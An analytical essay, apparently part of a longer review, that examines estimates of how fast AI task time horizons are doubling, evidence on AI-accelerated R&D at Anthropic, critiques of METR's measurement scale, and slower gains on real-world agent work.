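The estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months dates from November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to the test. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with answers a program can check.

Whether growth has recently sped up depends on which models and tasks we include. These are METR's estimates of the doubling time from January 2026, for two sets of tasks.

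| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their original estimates in both columns. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is much faster than the trend since 2019 but no faster than the trend METR had already found for models since 2024. Growth in the time horizon therefore seems to have sped up around 2024, and these figures show no clear slowdown or further acceleration since then.

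Joining estimates from different task sets can give a misleading growth rate. The May estimate of 16 hours was at the limit of what the old tasks could measure, while the November estimate of 27 hours came from new tasks. Comparing them suggests a sharp slowdown, with less than one doubling in six months. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon is enough by itself to obscure the growth rate. Reaching 27 hours nine months later implies a doubling time of nearly eight months if its true horizon was 12 hours, but less than four months if it was 5.3 hours.

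In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, she concluded that she had been much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed. She may have revised a reasonable forecast too far because of a single noisy estimate from a nearly saturated test.

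### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence that outsiders rarely see, including results from unreleased Anthropic models. METR worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

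The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index is roughly logarithmic. By one rule of thumb, each five-point increase corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A steady rise in the index therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, and a rise twice as fast halves the doubling time.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

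Other choices can give smaller effects. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

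Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's own reservations. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall progress. The earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth look like an acceleration. Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they answered quickly and because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

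METR also looked for anything that could soon stop the growth, and found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Looking for bottlenecks is more useful than any fitted curve, because researchers who know what a company depends on may see a shortage coming before growth slows. But METR was not confident in its conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

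The outlook covers only one year, much less than the seven years Alexander derived from the age of the trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a year contains just over three doublings, so the outlook is also compatible with a ceiling only a few doublings away.

### Unequal steps on the scale

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The reanalysis instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data.

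They found that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

The leading models passed through most of the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the fast growth in that period may reflect the tasks more than the models. Since then, the time horizon has grown from about one hour to more than 20 hours over a range where length does affect difficulty, so the same effect can't explain the later growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

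Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

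In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the broader objection that no measure of AI has a scale on which each step represents an equal improvement. Degrees on a thermometer are equal steps in temperature, and he argues that we would need a similar scale for AI to tell whether it is improving exponentially or stalling.

Claims about inflection points depend on how we measure growth. A logistic curve for the time horizon has an inflection point if we measure growth in hours or minutes, but not if we measure it in doublings, because the doublings slow down throughout. Ge and colleagues' inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore depended on measuring progress in minutes.

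A ceiling does not depend on the scale in the same way. If the time horizon stops rising, it stops whether we measure it in minutes, doublings or Nguyen and Fithian's units of difficulty. But the scale affects how far away the ceiling looks, because two doublings could be a small improvement on one part of METR's scale and a large one on another.

### Slower gains in real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Real work is often less tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's benchmark with data on how AI companies use their own systems. Naam estimates that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. For agents at Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

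If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would only be a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the pace METR measured. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that agents at OpenAI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

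OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for longer research tasks.

| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These agents were clearly still improving. Applying METR's equation to each pair of figures gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks but not close to a plateau. The estimate is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks and takes the middle of each group's range of lengths as the length of its tasks.

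Growth can be slower at 80% success because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as ambiguous instructions or broken tools. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for such reasons. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β at 1, this cuts its 80% horizon from a quarter of its 50% horizon to a sixteenth. If 20% of tasks are impossible, an agent can never reach 80%.

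Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for such failures and found that his conclusions hardly changed. But the right adjustment is uncertain, and people may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down success rates. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend. His evidence is good reason not to treat a 27-hour time horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work, but it does not show that agents' performance on real work is near a ceiling.

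AI performance depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Epoch AI found that progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived on three measures, all of which mainly cover programming and mathematics. Companies can train models intensively in these fields because a program can check the answers.

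Judgement is harder to train and to test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result shows that the systems are still weak at this kind of work, but not how quickly they are improving. If every design fails, a much better system can score zero along with a worse one, just as both can get full marks on an easy test.
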